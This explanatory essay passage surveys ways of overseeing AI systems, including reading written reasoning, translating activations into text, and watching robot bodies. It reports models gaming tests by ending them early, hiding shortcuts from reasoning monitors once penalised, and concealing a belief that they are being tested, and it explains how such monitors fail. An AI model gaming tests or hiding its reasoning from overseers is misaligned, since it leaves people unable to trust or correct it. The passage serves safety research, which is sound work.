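Their paper presents an argument and no experiment, but Ribeiro and colleagues had tested a similar idea with their wolf classifier. They showed 27 machine learning students some of its answers, including one where it mistook a husky in snow for a wolf. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 suggested that it might be using snow. After the researchers showed them which parts of each picture had determined the answer, only three trusted it, and 25 mentioned snow. The students understood the classifier far better, although it had not changed and had no body or new senses.

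But sharing people's concepts would not make a system honest. A system that had learned exactly what people mean by "safe" would also know when it was wrongly calling something safe, and could still do so.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

A person or another AI system can check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Naru News reports that in OpenAI research from 2025, a model sometimes ended a set of software tests early so that its program appeared to pass. An AI monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, while one that also read the reasoning caught 95%.

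Training can destroy this advantage. A developer might penalise a model for writing that it plans to cheat. Suppose an honest solution earns 5 points, a shortcut earns 10, and mentioning the shortcut loses 4. A shortcut the model mentions then scores 6 and one it hides scores 10. Both still beat the honest solution, so the penalty only encourages the model to hide the shortcut.

Google found a real example in a small training run that was not part of any product. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from the company's safety report. The model used words related to shortcuts 61% less often, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning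 them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who relied on the reasoning would have missed about one shortcut in nine at first and more than one in three later. In a similar run where the penalty couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention them less. Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

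Leaving the reasoning alone may not be enough. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. He adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Some models can also control what they write. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, and that nobody knew when it was released because no test for it existed yet.

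### Translating internal activity into text

Researchers can also look for what a model leaves out of its writing. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which encode what it is computing at each step. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of language models to translate them. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a description in English. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. Training reduces the difference between the two sets of numbers:

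error = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here h is the activation, V(h) is the verbalizer's description of it, and R is the reconstructor. Suppose an activation has two numbers, 3 and 4, instead of the thousands in a real one. If the description is "a medical question", the reconstructor outputs 3 and 1, for a squared error of 9. If it is "an urgent medical question", the reconstructor outputs 3 and 3, for a squared error of 1. Training therefore favours the description that mentions urgency.

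The score does not require the description to be true, or even readable. If the two models used "banana" as a code for urgency, the error would be just as low. However, both models start as copies of the model they are translating, so they tend to use ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the descriptions became more informative during training.

They used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that for 26% of a standard set of programming problems, the translations indicated that the model thought it was being tested, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Such a belief can make test results misleading, and a robot's face and movements probably wouldn't reveal it.

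Researchers can also check whether a description is connected to what the model does. They edit the description, have the reconstructor turn it back into numbers, and put those numbers into the model. In some cases, the model's output changed as the edit suggested it should. But the descriptions can contain false claims. A forum post, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, says that Anthropic judged most of the claims in them implausible. An auditor therefore has to look for recurring themes and confirm them another way.

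Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, wrote in December 2026 that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. The team now puts more effort into safety work that could be useful within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar shift that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a year earlier. Anthropic monitors models in use with systems based on translation tools, and its interpretability team also investigates what a model was "thinking" when it did something it shouldn't have. But Lindsey says the translation tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

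They also have to use words, which brings back the problem of meaning. The verbalizer begins as a copy of the model, so it may share the model's odd concepts. If the model's concept of a wolf were mostly snow, an accurate translation of its activity might still be "wolf".

### Combining these methods with a body

When a robot reaches for a patient's arm, a nurse can see where its hand is going and step in before it gets there. She needs no software, and the patient can see the hand too. She could learn the same thing from the robot's written reasoning, but she would have to stop watching the patient to read it. Translating activations requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a company selling robots may not give to a hospital. A body also helps in teaching the robot words, because the nurse can let it feel a bandage that is too tight.

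She can't tell from the robot's movement that it has mistaken her patient for someone else, or that it is being gentle only because it thinks this is an inspection. She might learn about the mistake from its written reasoning, and about both from a translation of its internal activity.

Developers could combine these methods by teaching the robot shared concepts, making its movements easy to follow, and running a monitor that compares what it says with its reasoning and activations. Suppose that reading the reasoning misses 36% of the robot's shortcuts and translating its activations misses half. If the misses were unrelated, 18% of the shortcuts would get past both checks. The share would probably be higher, because a mistaken concept or a very brief thought could get past both.

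Combining methods also gives developers more chances to repeat Google's accident. If they reward the robot when observers find its movements reassuring, it may learn to look reassuring no matter what it is about to do. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* raises the same worry about rewarding a model for harmless-looking activations. So developers need to keep some checks out of training, even when training on them would quickly make the robot look better.

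Giving the most visible role to the body creates a further risk. People often trust robots more than they should, so a nurse watching a robot arm move smoothly and precisely may dismiss the monitor's warning on a screen. The monitor should be able to stop the arm without her agreement.
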